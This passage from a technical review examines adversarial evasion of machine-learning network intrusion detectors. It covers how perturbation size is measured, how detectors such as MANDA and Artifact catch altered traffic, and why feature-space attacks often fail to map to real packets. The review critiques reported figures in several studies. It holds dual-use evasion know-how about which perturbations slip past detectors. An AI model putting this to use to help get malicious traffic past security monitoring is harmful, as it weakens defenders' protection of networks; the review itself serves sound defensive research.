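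The table compares four inputs. Its last column assumes that the population follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

| Input | Euclidean distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance | Share of the population at least this unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 99.5% |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.14 | 1.41 | 37% |
| (0.2, −0.2) | 0.28 | 2.83 | 1.8% |
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.01 | 13% |

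The inputs (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) are at the same Euclidean distance from the average, but the Mahalanobis distance of (0.1, −0.1) is 14 times as large. A detector that flags the 5% of inputs with the largest Mahalanobis distances would flag (0.2, −0.2) but not (2, 2), even though the Euclidean distance of (2, 2) is ten times as large.

Whether the detector flags an input depends on the original input as well as the perturbation, so measuring only the perturbation by Mahalanobis distance would not solve the problem. If the original is at the average, adding (0.2, −0.2) produces an input that the detector flags. If the original is at (−0.2, 0.2), adding the same perturbation moves a flagged input to the average, which the detector accepts.

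Some intrusion detectors also compare traffic with a population. Kitsune, a system for small network devices, learns to reproduce normal traffic from about 100 features. It scores each input by the root-mean-square error between the input and its reconstruction, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. In *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) altered 1,000 benign inputs with four attack methods. All four methods pushed every input across the threshold, but their mean L2 distances ranged from 3.61 to 10.8.

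One method changed only 1.2 features per input on average, which is a very small L0 distance. But its average L∞ distance was 4.49, meaning that the largest change to any one feature averaged 4.49 times the range that feature covered in training. An input can therefore differ from its original in a single feature and still be far outside the range the detector learned as normal.

Crossing the threshold was harder in the other direction. Only two of the four methods then worked reliably, with mean L2 distances of 8.1 and 8.5, compared with 4.6 and 3.6 for the same methods before. Clements and colleagues suggest that the threshold lies much closer to the benign inputs than to the malicious ones. (Their names for the two tests conflict with the inputs they describe, so the directions given here follow the inputs.)

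### When a minimal change is a clue

Wang and colleagues built MANDA, an adversarial-input detector, on two observations about altered traffic. It tends to stay near the cluster of its original class, even after the classifier gives it another label. It also tends to lie near the decision boundary, because an attack that keeps its changes small moves the input little further than is needed to cross it.

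A detector can sometimes identify an altered input because it lies near the decision boundary, where random noise easily changes its label. In the linear classifier example, the image with a score of 0.5 can be altered just enough to bring its score to −0.01. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value then changes the altered image's label about 43% of the time, but almost never changes the original's. If the perturbation moved the score less far below zero, noise would change the label even more often.

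MANDA's boundary check works in this way. It adds noise to an input several times and measures how much the classifier's output varies. A separate cluster check compares the classifier's output q with the output p of another model, which labels an input according to the known examples around it:

cluster score = ‖p‖ + ‖q‖ − ‖p + q‖.

When both models are certain, the score is 0 if they agree and 2 − √2, or about 0.59, if they disagree. MANDA combines the two checks into one result.

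Wang and colleagues tested the detector on successful adversarial examples from three attacks, mixed with an equal number of clean inputs. FGSM changes an input in one step, BIM takes several smaller steps, and Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The attacks could change each alterable feature by at most 5% of its range. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each detector caught when set to flag 5% of clean inputs. Artifact is an older detector that looks for inputs in sparsely populated regions and for uncertainty in the classifier.

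| Attack | Mean L2 distance | Boundary check | Cluster check | MANDA | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.58 | 17% | 94% | 93% | 13% |
| BIM | 1.58 | 28% | 98% | 98% | 15% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.58 | 71% | 98% | 96% | 28% |

The mean L2 distance was the same for all three attacks, but the boundary check's detection rate varied from 17% to 71%. The rate was highest for the attack most strongly optimized to keep its changes small, as expected from the boundary observation. The cluster check accounted for most of the detections, and on this dataset it detected slightly more attacks alone than in combination with the boundary check at this false-alarm rate.

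In Wang and colleagues' detailed results, MANDA as a whole detected 95.93% of the examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, not the 98.41% the paper gives as its headline figure. The 98.41% is the cluster check's detection rate against BIM.

In their 2021 conference paper, Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector. Their later version also tests examples that the classifier mislabels with more confidence. As the gap in confidence between the wrong and the right class rose from 10% to 80%, the boundary check's AUC fell from 0.932 to 0.895. (AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The cluster check's AUC rose slightly, from 0.965 to 0.969, because a confident wrong label conflicts more strongly with the cluster. The test covered only one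 way an attacker could respond to the detector, and that response targeted the boundary check.

On CICIDS2017, where the classifier distinguished several types of attack, the boundary check had to flag 83% of clean inputs to catch 95% of FGSM examples. MANDA as a whole flagged 6.7% at the same detection rate. Wang and colleagues explain that the same distance can be large near one boundary and small near another. An input 0.8 from the boundary is not close to it if the two classes are 1 apart, but is very close if they are 100 apart, so noise of one fixed strength can't suit both cases.

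The cluster check assumes that malicious traffic stays near the malicious cluster after it is altered. Wang and colleagues argue that it will, because it must keep the essential property of its class, and they do not count an input that moves into the benign cluster as a successful adversarial example. The assumption deserves more doubt than the paper gives it, because the cluster consists of feature vectors, while the harm comes from what the packets do. Whether traffic with benign-looking features can still do harm has to be checked on the traffic itself and cannot be settled by definition.

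### Whether large changes are easier to detect

Zolbayar and colleagues, by contrast, limited their perturbations by L2, partly because, they say, large L2 changes are generally easier for statistics-based intrusion detectors to find. Their comparison with other norms is limited but sound, since an L∞ budget lets every feature change by the full amount at once, and an L0 budget lets a single feature become an obvious outlier.

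They offer no test or citation for the claim about detection, but the mathematics of Mahalanobis distance gives it partial support. For any perturbation,

‖δ‖₂ / s_max ≤ Mahalanobis length of δ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ / s_min,

where s_max and s_min are the population's standard deviations in the directions where it varies most and least. A perturbation that is large enough in L2 must therefore be large in Mahalanobis terms too, and will take an ordinary input far outside the population. Below that point, L2 is a poor guide. In the example with two features, s_max is 1.41 and s_min is 0.1, so perturbations of equal L2 size can differ by a factor of 14.

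For some sets of traffic features, there is no upper limit. If a flow's total packet count always equals its forward count plus its backward count, the population does not vary in directions that break this rule, and s_min is zero. Any change that makes the three counts inconsistent is then a clue, however small its L2 norm.

Zolbayar and colleagues suggest that very small distances could help defenders. An attacker who probes an intrusion detector may send many nearly identical flows, so a defender could group similar flows and treat extremely small Euclidean distances between them as a warning. They did not test this idea. The defender would compare only the flows it has received, so it wouldn't need access to the original flows that the attacker modified.

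### Inputs that resemble the population

*NetDiffuser* partly tests whether closeness to the population affects detection. It uses a generative model to keep altered flows statistically similar to real ones, and compares the results with those of ordinary attacks. It measures how similar the full set of altered flows is to the full set of originals, using two distances. Wasserstein distance is the least average movement needed to turn one set's distribution into the other's. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average positions of the two sets after a transformation that also captures differences in the shape of their distributions.

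The table gives the results for a neural network with one hidden layer, with FGSM as the ordinary attack.

| Dataset | Attack | MMD | Artifact's AUC | MANDA's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | FGSM | 0.490 | 0.999 | 0.918 |
| UNSW-NB15 | NetDiffuser with FGSM | 0.004 | 0.502 | 0.758 |
| CICIDS2017 | FGSM | 0.593 | 0.990 | 0.890 |
| CICIDS2017 | NetDiffuser with FGSM | 0.036 | 0.525 | 0.858 |
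| CICDDoS2019 | FGSM | 0.632 | 0.941 | 0.993 |
| CICDDoS2019 | NetDiffuser with FGSM | 0.173 | 0.632 | 0.922 |

Both detectors did worse on all three datasets when the altered flows resembled the population more closely. The accuracy of Artifact, which flags inputs in sparse regions, fell almost to chance level on two of the datasets. MANDA's performance dropped much less, perhaps because its cluster check tests for disagreement about the label and can work even when the input isn't unusual.

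However, the fall in MMD did not predict how far detection would fall. On CICIDS2017, MMD fell by 94%, but MANDA's AUC fell only from 0.890 to 0.858. For a convolutional network on CICDDoS2019, MMD fell from 0.484 to 0.127 while MANDA's AUC stayed at about 0.998. The 0.998 figure may be an error, since the intrusion detector's accuracy after MANDA had filtered the traffic was 88%, compared with 98% for ordinary FGSM.

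MMD and Wasserstein distance can also disagree. In a test on the same convolutional network with a stronger basic attack, NetDiffuser reduced MMD from 0.134 to 0.096 but raised Wasserstein distance from 0.037 to 0.103. Detection became harder, with MANDA's AUC falling from 0.997 to 0.951, although a reader with only the Wasserstein figures would have expected it to become easier.

Neither measure limits how far an individual flow can move. If every flow in a set became a copy of a different flow in that set, with each flow copied once, both distances would be zero however large the individual changes. *NetDiffuser* does not report L2 distances, so its results do not show whether Zolbayar and colleagues are right about large L2 changes.

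Many of the altered flows also did not fool the intrusion detector. On UNSW-NB15, the detector's accuracy was 89.1% before any attack, 16.4% under FGSM and 65.7% under NetDiffuser. When an altered flow still gets its correct label, MANDA's cluster check has no disagreement to find. If the detection tests included such flows, part of the fall in AUC came from failed attacks.

The reported success rates also need careful reading because *NetDiffuser* calculates them after MANDA has filtered the traffic. On UNSW-NB15, these rates are 47.5% for NetDiffuser and 30.2% for FGSM. Applying the same formula to the accuracies without MANDA gives 26% for NetDiffuser and 82% for FGSM. Turning MANDA on against NetDiffuser lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 46.8%.

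### Testing a detector directly

Researchers have to run a detector on altered inputs to find out whether it would flag them. The useful result is a named detector's detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, because the detection rate can change greatly with the false-alarm rate. In Wang and colleagues' tests on NSL-KDD, the detector Artifact caught 15% of BIM examples when it flagged 5% of clean inputs, but 96% when it flagged 15% of clean inputs, so either result alone would be misleading.

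Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be too high. A network that carries a million clean flows a day would produce 50,000 false alarms, far more than analysts could investigate. The NSL-KDD tests used equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, but nearly all flows on a real network would be clean.

A detector's name may not be enough to predict its performance either. *NetDiffuser* found that Artifact outperformed MANDA against ordinary attacks on CICIDS2017. For FGSM, Artifact's AUC was 0.990 and MANDA's was 0.890. Wang and colleagues had found the reverse on the same dataset, with AUCs of 0.922 for Artifact and 0.964 for MANDA. *NetDiffuser* suggests that differences in data preparation and implementation explain the conflicting results. The classification tasks also differed, because Wang and colleagues' classifier had to identify the type of attack.

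Results from a detector built for another purpose are weak evidence of how detectable an input is. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) checked its adversarial traffic with Isolation Forest, a general method for finding unusual data points. The method caught 16% of the adversarial traffic, and 54% of its alarms were correct. Together with its overall accuracy of 56%, these figures imply that it also flagged about 11% of benign traffic, so it barely distinguished the two. The result shows that Isolation Forest was unsuitable for this traffic, but not how well a purpose-built detector would have worked.

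*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* tests two detectors designed for one family of attacks that alters only packet timing. One of them, the Residual Localisation Detector, calculates how much of the intrusion detector's reconstruction error falls on the timing features. It caught 99.7% of 39,058 altered windows of traffic and raised 2 false alarms on the same number of clean ones.

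That average includes detection rates of only 28% for port scanning and 24% for service detection on one device, a smart light bulb. The detector missed only 111 windows in all, so these two cases included at most about 150 of the altered windows. A test with more traffic of this kind would have produced a much lower average.

The perturbations in this test were also large, up to half of the full range for each timing value, so the high detection rate is little evidence of how well the detector would catch small changes. The other detector, which checks directly for unusual timing patterns, caught 98.6% of 1,342 altered windows with one false alarm. The researchers ran it on traffic they had saved and read back in, a process that weakens these perturbations.

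Some studies report how often altered traffic evades a whole detection system. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026), four types of intrusion detector caught between 49% and 64% of adversarial traffic on average, and between 60% and 70% with an added defence. But with the defence, a decision tree's detection rate fell from 50% to 39% against examples made with a random forest, which combines many trees. A higher detection rate is hard to judge without the false-alarm rate, because a system can catch more adversarial traffic by flagging more traffic of every kind.

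*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) uses an index that rises with correct classification of all traffic and falls with successful attacks. A group of models trained to separate normal, malicious and adversarial traffic reduced the average success rate of attacks from 41% to 3%. It scored 0.98 on the index, and many false alarms would have lowered that score. All the adversarial examples came from attacks on a single substitute neural network, so the 3% does not cover attacks aimed directly at the group.

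## What a distance between traffic feature vectors measures

The colour values in an image all have the same range and measure the same kind of quantity, but the features of a network flow do not. A flow's feature vector contains seconds, bytes, packet counts and port numbers, so someone has to decide how many bytes count as much as one second before a norm can combine them. That decision often affects the distance more than the change to the traffic does.

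### Units, scales and categories

Take a flow with four features: duration in microseconds, bytes, packets and destination port. One flow is (1,000,000; 5,000; 10; 80) and another is (1,000,000; 5,000; 1; 22). Port 80 usually carries web traffic, and port 22 usually carries SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer. The second vector therefore describes a different kind of conversation, in one packet instead of ten. (Whether any real packet could fit that description is a separate question.)

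The Euclidean distance between the two vectors is √(9² + 58²), or about 58.7. Their cosine similarity is only about 2 parts in a billion below 1, because they share a value of a million microseconds, which is far larger than their other values.

If the first flow keeps its port and packet count but lasts 58.7 microseconds longer, its distance from the original is again 58.7, although hardly any network operator would care about such a short delay.

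Writing the duration in seconds leaves the first distance at 58.7 but shrinks the second to 0.0000587. It also lowers the cosine similarity of the web and SSH flows to 0.99993, about 40,000 times further from 1 than before, though the traffic is the same. The table also includes two other common ways of preparing the features, assuming the longest flow in the data lasts 120 seconds and the largest has 1,000 packets.

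| How the features are written | L2 for the new port and packet count | L2 for the 58.7-microsecond delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, duration in microseconds | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| Raw, duration in seconds | 58.7 | 0.0000587 |
| Every feature scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.009 | 0.0000005 |
| The same, but with a one-hot port | 1.41 | 0.0000005 |

In the third row, nearly all of the 0.009 comes from the packet count. The move from port 22 to port 80 contributes 58/65,535, or about 0.0009. A move from port 80 to port 8080, which also often carries web traffic, would contribute 0.12, about 138 times as much. Port numbers are labels, so the numerical difference between two of them is a poor measure of how different the services are.

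One-hot encoding avoids this false order by giving each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. Any change of category turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so its L2 size is always √2, or about 1.41. The move from port 80 to 8080 is then as large as the move from 80 to 22. *ConCap* groups ports into three ranges, which makes the size of the move from 22 to 80 zero. That move would exceed an L2 budget of 0.1 under one-hot encoding but not under the other two encodings.

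Label encoding numbers the categories instead. If the protocols TCP, UDP and ICMP become 0, 1 and 2, TCP is twice as far from ICMP as from UDP, only because of the order in which they were listed. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) avoids label encoding because this unintended order can distort distances.

With ordinary quantities too, the same scaled change can be small for one flow and large for another. On a duration feature scaled over 120 seconds, a change of 0.01 means 1.2 seconds, which adds 1% to a two-minute flow but more than triples a half-second flow. The scale also depends on the most extreme flow in the data. Adding one flow of 100,000 packets to the dataset would shrink the scaled drop from ten packets to one from 0.009 to 0.00009.

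### A hundredth of a standard deviation

Many studies standardise features instead, which means subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) standardises 30 features of about 1.2 million flows from connected devices. The features include the flow identifier, both ports, the protocol and the timestamp, all represented as numbers.

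They trained three classifiers to recognise benign traffic and eleven types of attack. One is a network that they call a CNN, although its layers are fully connected rather than convolutional. The others are a random forest and an LSTM, which is a network designed for sequences. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy when FGSM could move each feature by up to ε standard deviations.

| Budget ε | "CNN" | LSTM | Random forest |
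|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |

The forest has no gradient, so Raj and colleagues attacked it with examples made against the CNN. The forest lost 73 percentage points at the smallest budget. The CNN lost less than 4 points on those examples at ε = 0.01.

Raj and colleagues say that budgets up to 0.1 correspond to "modest changes in flow statistics" that an attacker could plausibly make, but elsewhere they call attacks at 0.1 aggressive and say they significantly alter the flow. They also mistakenly describe 0.01 as 1% of the normalised feature range, when it is 1% of a standard deviation.

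Whether a change is modest depends on each feature's standard deviation. If destination ports were spread evenly over all possible values, the standard deviation would be about 18,900, and a budget of 0.01 would allow a move of 189 ports, enough to turn port 22 into port 80. If timestamps were spread evenly over one day, the same budget would allow a shift of about four minutes. If a million flow identifiers were numbered in a list, it would allow a jump of about 2,900 places, to an unrelated flow. The protocol value could move a small fraction of the way from TCP to UDP, to a number that doesn't correspond to any protocol.

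Packet counts raise a further problem because a few huge flows can inflate the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 1,000 packets, a change of 0.01 standard deviations would be ten packets. That is trivial for a flood of traffic, but it could leave a two-packet flow with twelve packets or minus eight. Zaro's study, by contrast, converted its budgets back into raw units, so readers can judge their size.

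The forest's collapse shows that near-perfect accuracy on ordinary traffic doesn't protect against small L∞ changes to standardised vectors. It doesn't show that an attacker could get real traffic past the forest with barely noticeable changes. Raj and colleagues concede in their limitations that the attacks produce "broken network packet samples". It also doesn't show that tree-based models are generally this fragile. In Wang and colleagues' test on other data, examples made against a neural network lowered a decision tree's accuracy by only 7 points.

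The forest's accuracy of 26.8% is close to what it would get by labelling every flow benign, because benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set. Its F1 score, which combines how many flows of a class the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class, is also close. Averaged over the classes and weighted by their size, F1 would be 0.114 if every flow were labelled benign, and the reported figure is 0.116. The forest may therefore have labelled nearly every flow benign, including nearly all the attacks. But Raj and colleagues write that its classification of benign traffic failed too, which doesn't fit this explanation.

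The timestamp and flow identifier may have contributed to the high accuracy and to the collapse. Researchers who record attacks in a laboratory usually run each one at a particular time between particular machines. A forest can learn timestamp cut-offs that separate those periods, so changing a timestamp by a few minutes could move a flow across a cut-off. Raj and colleagues don't report results with these features removed.

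Raj and colleagues also report a CLEVER score, which is normally an estimate of the smallest perturbation that would change a model's answer. They calculate it as the average L2 distance between 100 flows of the same class. They report values below 1.5 for several kinds of network scan and above 8 for password guessing, and take the low values as a sign of vulnerability. However, their formula doesn't involve a model, so it would give the same result for all three classifiers. It measures how spread out a class is, and a tightly packed class can still be far from any decision boundary.

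### Harmless packets far from their originals

The feature distance can also be large when the traffic remains harmless. Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, altered benign messages from industrial sensors so that intrusion detectors would raise false alarms. The receiving server accepted the altered messages, which still carried ordinary sensor readings. Four detectors had classified the original type of message perfectly, but they misclassified 80% to 100% of the 83,016 altered packets.

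The original and altered packets had low average similarity, with a cosine similarity of 0.3987 and a Pearson correlation of 0.3722. Ahsan and Liu describe this as moderate similarity without close alignment in direction, and consider the result intuitive because they changed only a few fields of each packet.

Neither score measures how many features changed, though. Suppose a vector has Euclidean length 9.6 and one of its features rises from zero to 22. The cosine similarity falls to 0.40, even if the other 29 or 59 features stay the same. It is also 0.40 if a vector consists of ten one-hot features and six of them change category.

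The scores also give little information about the detectors' verdicts. The table compares the altered packets with five classes of real attack and shows how many times in total the four detectors wrongly chose each class.

| Attack class | Cosine similarity to the altered packets | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading | 0.054 | 43% |
| Password | 0.057 | 15% |
| Vulnerability scanner | 0.071 | 37% |
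| XSS (malicious code in web pages) | 0.076 | 3% |
| DDoS over HTTP (flooding a web server) | 0.082 | 2% |

By cosine similarity, the altered packets were several times closer to their originals than to any attack, but most detectors never classified them as benign. The detectors most often assigned them to the class with the lowest similarity score. Ahsan and Liu found the similarity analysis inconclusive and went on to measure distances.

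The altered packets were on average 21.99 from the originals in Euclidean distance, whereas real attacks were 3.9 to 4.3 away. Using distance from ordinary sensor traffic to measure harm would therefore rate the harmless packets as about five times worse than the attacks. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, gives a similar ranking, with 0.62 for the altered packets and between 0.01 and 0.02 for the attacks. Ahsan and Liu point out that this divergence compares whole distributions and isn't designed to separate classes.

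Their Mahalanobis distances, which should account for how features normally vary, are weaker evidence than they look. The figures are 21,992 for the altered packets and 3,909 to 4,232 for the attacks, each about 1,000 times the Euclidean distance. This may be because many features never vary in the original messages, in which case the formula divides by zero unless the software adds a small constant to every variance. A constant of one millionth would multiply distances along those features by 1,000, so the Mahalanobis figures would largely be the Euclidean ones multiplied by 1,000.

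A category value that never occurred in training has no column of its own, so its distance from a known value depends on how the designer handles it. The L2 distance is 1.41 if the designer adds a column for the new value, and 1 if the designer drops the value and leaves all the columns at zero. Ahsan and Liu give an example in which three columns become twelve once unseen values get their own.

### Who would notice

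Nobody in an ordinary monitoring system looks at the feature vectors that the extraction program sends to the classifier. In the security centre that Ahsan and Liu describe, analysts investigate the alerts that the detector raises, and their simulation allows 30 seconds for each. An analyst who opens an alert may see that the packet is harmless. If the detector wrongly classifies an attack as benign, it raises no alert, so it doesn't matter whether a person would have noticed the change.

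People do read other kinds of tables. A doctor may look at a patient's record, or a bank clerk at a loan application. He et al. (2024) argued that people spot changes in such records more easily than changes in pictures. They showed a koala photograph that looks the same after being altered, and a diabetes record whose numbers visibly change.

That comparison assumes the reader has both versions. Someone who sees only a flow of 5,040 bytes has no reason to suspect that it used to have 5,000. A change to port 22 might look odd to an analyst who knows the machine is a web server, even though its scaled size is only 0.0009. What people notice in a table depends on what they know about the columns, and norms don't include that knowledge.

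Showing that a change to a flow is imperceptible would require a test in which people look at the packets, a summary or an alert.

### Measures for tabular data

He and colleagues proposed four formulas in 2024 for assessing what they call the imperceptibility of changes to tables.

| Measure | What it calculates | Reason for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | L1, L2 or L∞ distance | The altered record should stay close to the original |
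| Sparsity | Number of changed features (L0) | Tables have few columns, so each changed one matters more |
| Deviation | Mahalanobis distance | The altered record should fit the normal variation in the data |
| Sensitivity | Each change divided by that feature's standard deviation, then added up | A change stands out more in a feature that hardly varies |

Lower values are better on all four measures. The name "sparsity" is confusing here because a high value means that many features changed. Duhme and colleagues use the word in the opposite sense in their measures of image perturbations.

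Sensitivity is the L1 distance on standardised features, and it covers only numerical ones. If the port is treated as a category, changing it from a web port to the SSH port adds nothing to the distance. He et al. also list three properties that they assess by examining cases: whether fixed attributes stay fixed, whether values remain realistic, and whether related features still agree.

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, applied the four formulas to five attacks, four models and eleven datasets. The datasets cover subjects such as income, electricity, wine and breast cancer. None contains network traffic, so the results are relevant here mainly as a test of the measures. Two of the attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and DeepFool, search for the smallest L2 change that crosses a decision boundary. FGSM, BIM and PGD keep the change within an L∞ limit. PGD resembles BIM but starts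 from a random nearby point.

On the income data, the two L2 attacks produced examples much closer to the originals than the L∞ attacks did. The average L2 distance was 0.00 to 0.13 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, depending on the model, and 0.30 to 0.41 for DeepFool. For the L∞ attacks it was mostly between 0.64 and 1.96, but PGD reached 4.42. By the deviation formula, 14% to 34% of Carlini and Wagner's examples were outliers, as were 20% to 46% of DeepFool's and nearly all of those from the L∞ attacks.

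The gap varied by dataset. On breast cancer data, even the two L2 attacks had outlier rates of 67% to 93%. On a dataset of speech sounds, BIM's rate against one model was only 11%. *TabAttackBench* also concludes that L2 attacks change fewer features, but in the 2024 study DeepFool changed more features than FGSM on income data, an average of 4.7 compared with 3.7 for a neural network.

Encoding also affects these counts. The income data have 6 numerical and 8 categorical features, which one-hot encoding turns into 105 columns. An attack that changes all 6 numerical features and nothing else alters 43% of the original features but only 6% of the columns. Changing the value of one categorical feature changes two columns.

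Some of the distances reported in *TabAttackBench* are too large for its stated budget. The paper gives a common L∞ budget of 0.3 for comparing FGSM, BIM and PGD. The income data has 105 columns, so the largest possible L2 distance is 0.3 × √105, or 3.07, but PGD's reported distance is 4.42. On the breast cancer data, the maximum is 1.64, but PGD's distance against one model is 2.11. The appendix lists the budget that suited each combination of attack and model. For this model, the budgets are 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM, which fit the reported distances. If the comparison used these budgets, PGD's distance was six times BIM's at least partly because PGD had ten times the budget.

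Distances can also be very small because an attack left its input unchanged. Against logistic regression on the speech data, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 0% of the features and had an L2 distance of zero. *TabAttackBench* describes this as exceptional proximity, but any attack that returns its input unchanged would get a perfect result on all four measures.

The deviation formula has a different weakness. It compares the Mahalanobis length of the perturbation x′ − x with a cut-off meant for a single record's distance from the population average. For the two closely correlated features used earlier to illustrate Mahalanobis distance, the perturbation (0.2, −0.2) has a length of 2.83, above the usual 5% cut-off of 2.45. The formula would therefore count the altered record as an outlier even if the perturbation had made it exactly average.

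*TabAttackBench* combines the four measures into one score by replacing each value v with ln(1 + v) and taking the harmonic mean. A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest values, and low values are good here, so one good result can outweigh three poor ones. An attack that changed every feature, turned every record into an outlier and had an L2 distance of 1 would still score about 0.04 if its sensitivity was 0.01. The benchmark counts any score below 0.181, the lowest score for random noise, as imperceptible.

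By this score, DeepFool offered the best balance between fooling the models and staying imperceptible. The L∞ attacks fooled the models but counted as perceptible, while Carlini and Wagner's examples counted as imperceptible but often failed. The benchmark didn't test human readers, so its ranking reflects only how the formulas define imperceptibility.

He and colleagues suggest that Gower's distance may suit tables that mix numerical and categorical features better. It divides each numerical difference by the feature's range to give a value between 0 and 1, scores each categorical feature 0 if it is the same and 1 if it differs, and averages the results. For the four-feature flow, the new port and packet count come to 0.25 and the 58.7-microsecond delay to about 0.0000001, which is closer to how an analyst would see them. But a change from port 80 to port 8080 also comes to 0.25, even if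 the same web service is running on both.

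## Whether a small feature change leaves the traffic possible and the attack working

Gower's distance, like the other formulas for tabular data, compares two lists of numbers, but an attacker has to send real packets that still do what the original packets did.

### From packets to numbers, but not back

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write feature extraction as a function φ(z) = x, where z is a real object, such as a program or a sequence of packets, and x is its feature vector. In most cases φ has no inverse, because several objects can share a vector and some vectors belong to no object. Most of the paper's examples come from software, but the same difficulty arises with traffic.

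Suppose the features are packet count, total bytes and mean packet length. Three packets of 100 bytes give (3, 300, 100), as do packets of 50, 100 and 150 bytes in any order and tens of thousands of other combinations. The vector (3, 300, 120) is only 20 away, but no set of packets can produce it, because three packets with a mean length of 120 bytes would contain 360 bytes.

The vector may also leave out the payload, which is the content that packets carry. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, study detectors that ignore the payload. They consider this the usual design, since inspecting content is slow and encryption can make it impossible. With such a detector, a web request that carries malicious database commands can have the same vector as a harmless request of the same length and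 timing, so the distance between them is zero even though only one is an attack. Han and colleagues therefore treat attacks of this kind as outside these detectors' scope and study floods, scans and other attacks that depend on volume or repetition.

Even without an inverse mapping from features to objects, a successful attack on the features can guarantee a successful attack with a real object. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that this holds if, for every permitted perturbation δ, some change to the object produces exactly the features x + δ. Images meet this condition because an attacker can set every pixel, but traffic generally doesn't.

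A companion theorem shows that a real attack can exist only if some perturbation that respects the domain's constraints fools the model. A norm budget is not one of those constraints, because real traffic does not have to stay within it. An attack may therefore still exist even if a search finds no adversarial vector within a small L2 budget.

### Numbers that have to agree

Many traffic features are calculated from the same packets, so they constrain each other:

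- minimum packet length ≤ mean packet length ≤ maximum packet length
- total bytes = packet count × mean packet length
- rate = bytes ÷ duration

In the earlier example of how units affect distance, the altered four-feature flow had one packet and lasted one second. This is impossible because duration is measured from the first packet to the last, so a one-packet flow has a duration of zero.

Even a very small perturbation can make a flow's features inconsistent with each other. Take a flow of 5,000 bytes that lasts 2 seconds, at a rate of 2,500 bytes per second. If the byte count rises by 1% and nothing else changes, the recorded rate is wrong, because it should now be 2,525. Adding a single byte, a rise of 0.02%, also makes the recorded rate wrong. The possible combinations of bytes, duration and rate form a curved surface in three-dimensional space, and a step in almost any direction leaves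 that surface, however short the step is.

For counts and yes-or-no features, a very small change can be impossible in real traffic even when a larger one is possible. A packet count can only change by whole packets, and a yes-or-no feature can only switch between 0 and 1. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, an attack can move a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 0.1 or from 1 to 0.9, which are meaningless values, but it cannot make the full switch.

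*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) calls a vector that breaks the rules of TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols, "manifestly adversarial", and gives negative port numbers as an example. In practice, such a vector would rarely reach the detector. No packet has a negative port number, so an attacker who could only send packets could not produce the vector in this example.

*A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) lists four kinds of constraint that Alhussien and colleagues built into their attacks. Some features must stay fixed, each feature has permitted values, related features must agree, and the altered data must keep the statistical distribution of the original data. A norm budget enforces none of these. The last constraint differs from the others because traffic can be statistically unusual and still possible.

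A perturb-ability score rates features by how open they are to manipulation. Han and colleagues use a similar score to defend a detector. They measure how far altered traffic moved each feature towards a value that the detector would accept, then remove the 20% of features that were easiest to exploit. In most of their tests, this cut the evasion rate by more than 50%, while the detector's F1 score on ordinary traffic changed by no more than 5%.

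### Side-effect features

An attacker who wants to change one feature of real traffic usually has to change others as well. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features and write them as η:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where T is the change to the real object, δ is the perturbation that the attacker wanted and η is whatever else changed because the object had to remain realistic. In an Android app, for example, adding a call to a system function also requires valid parameters and imported code, which may alter further features.

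The same thing happens in a one-second flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes. Suppose the intended change is to add one packet, and the smallest packet that will work is 100 bytes. The duration stays the same.

| Feature | Original | Intended change δ | Side effect η | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | +1 | 0 | 11 |
| Bytes | 5,000 | 0 | +100 | 5,100 |
| Mean packet length | 500 | 0 | −36.4 | 463.6 |
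| Bytes per second | 5,000 | 0 | +100 | 5,100 |

In these raw units, the intended perturbation has an L2 size of 1, but the perturbation in real traffic would be about 146. Rescaling the features would change this ratio but would not remove the side effects. A paper that reports only the size of δ may therefore understate how much the features of working traffic would have to change.

Side effects can also change the detector's classification. The attacker chose δ to lower the detector's maliciousness score, but the side effects η follow from the rules of the domain and may lower the score further or raise it again. Pierazzi and colleagues add that the attacker generally can't calculate η in advance, and that the same addition may have different side effects on two different objects. So no standard correction can turn a feature-space distance into a distance for real traffic.

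### Records that no traffic could produce

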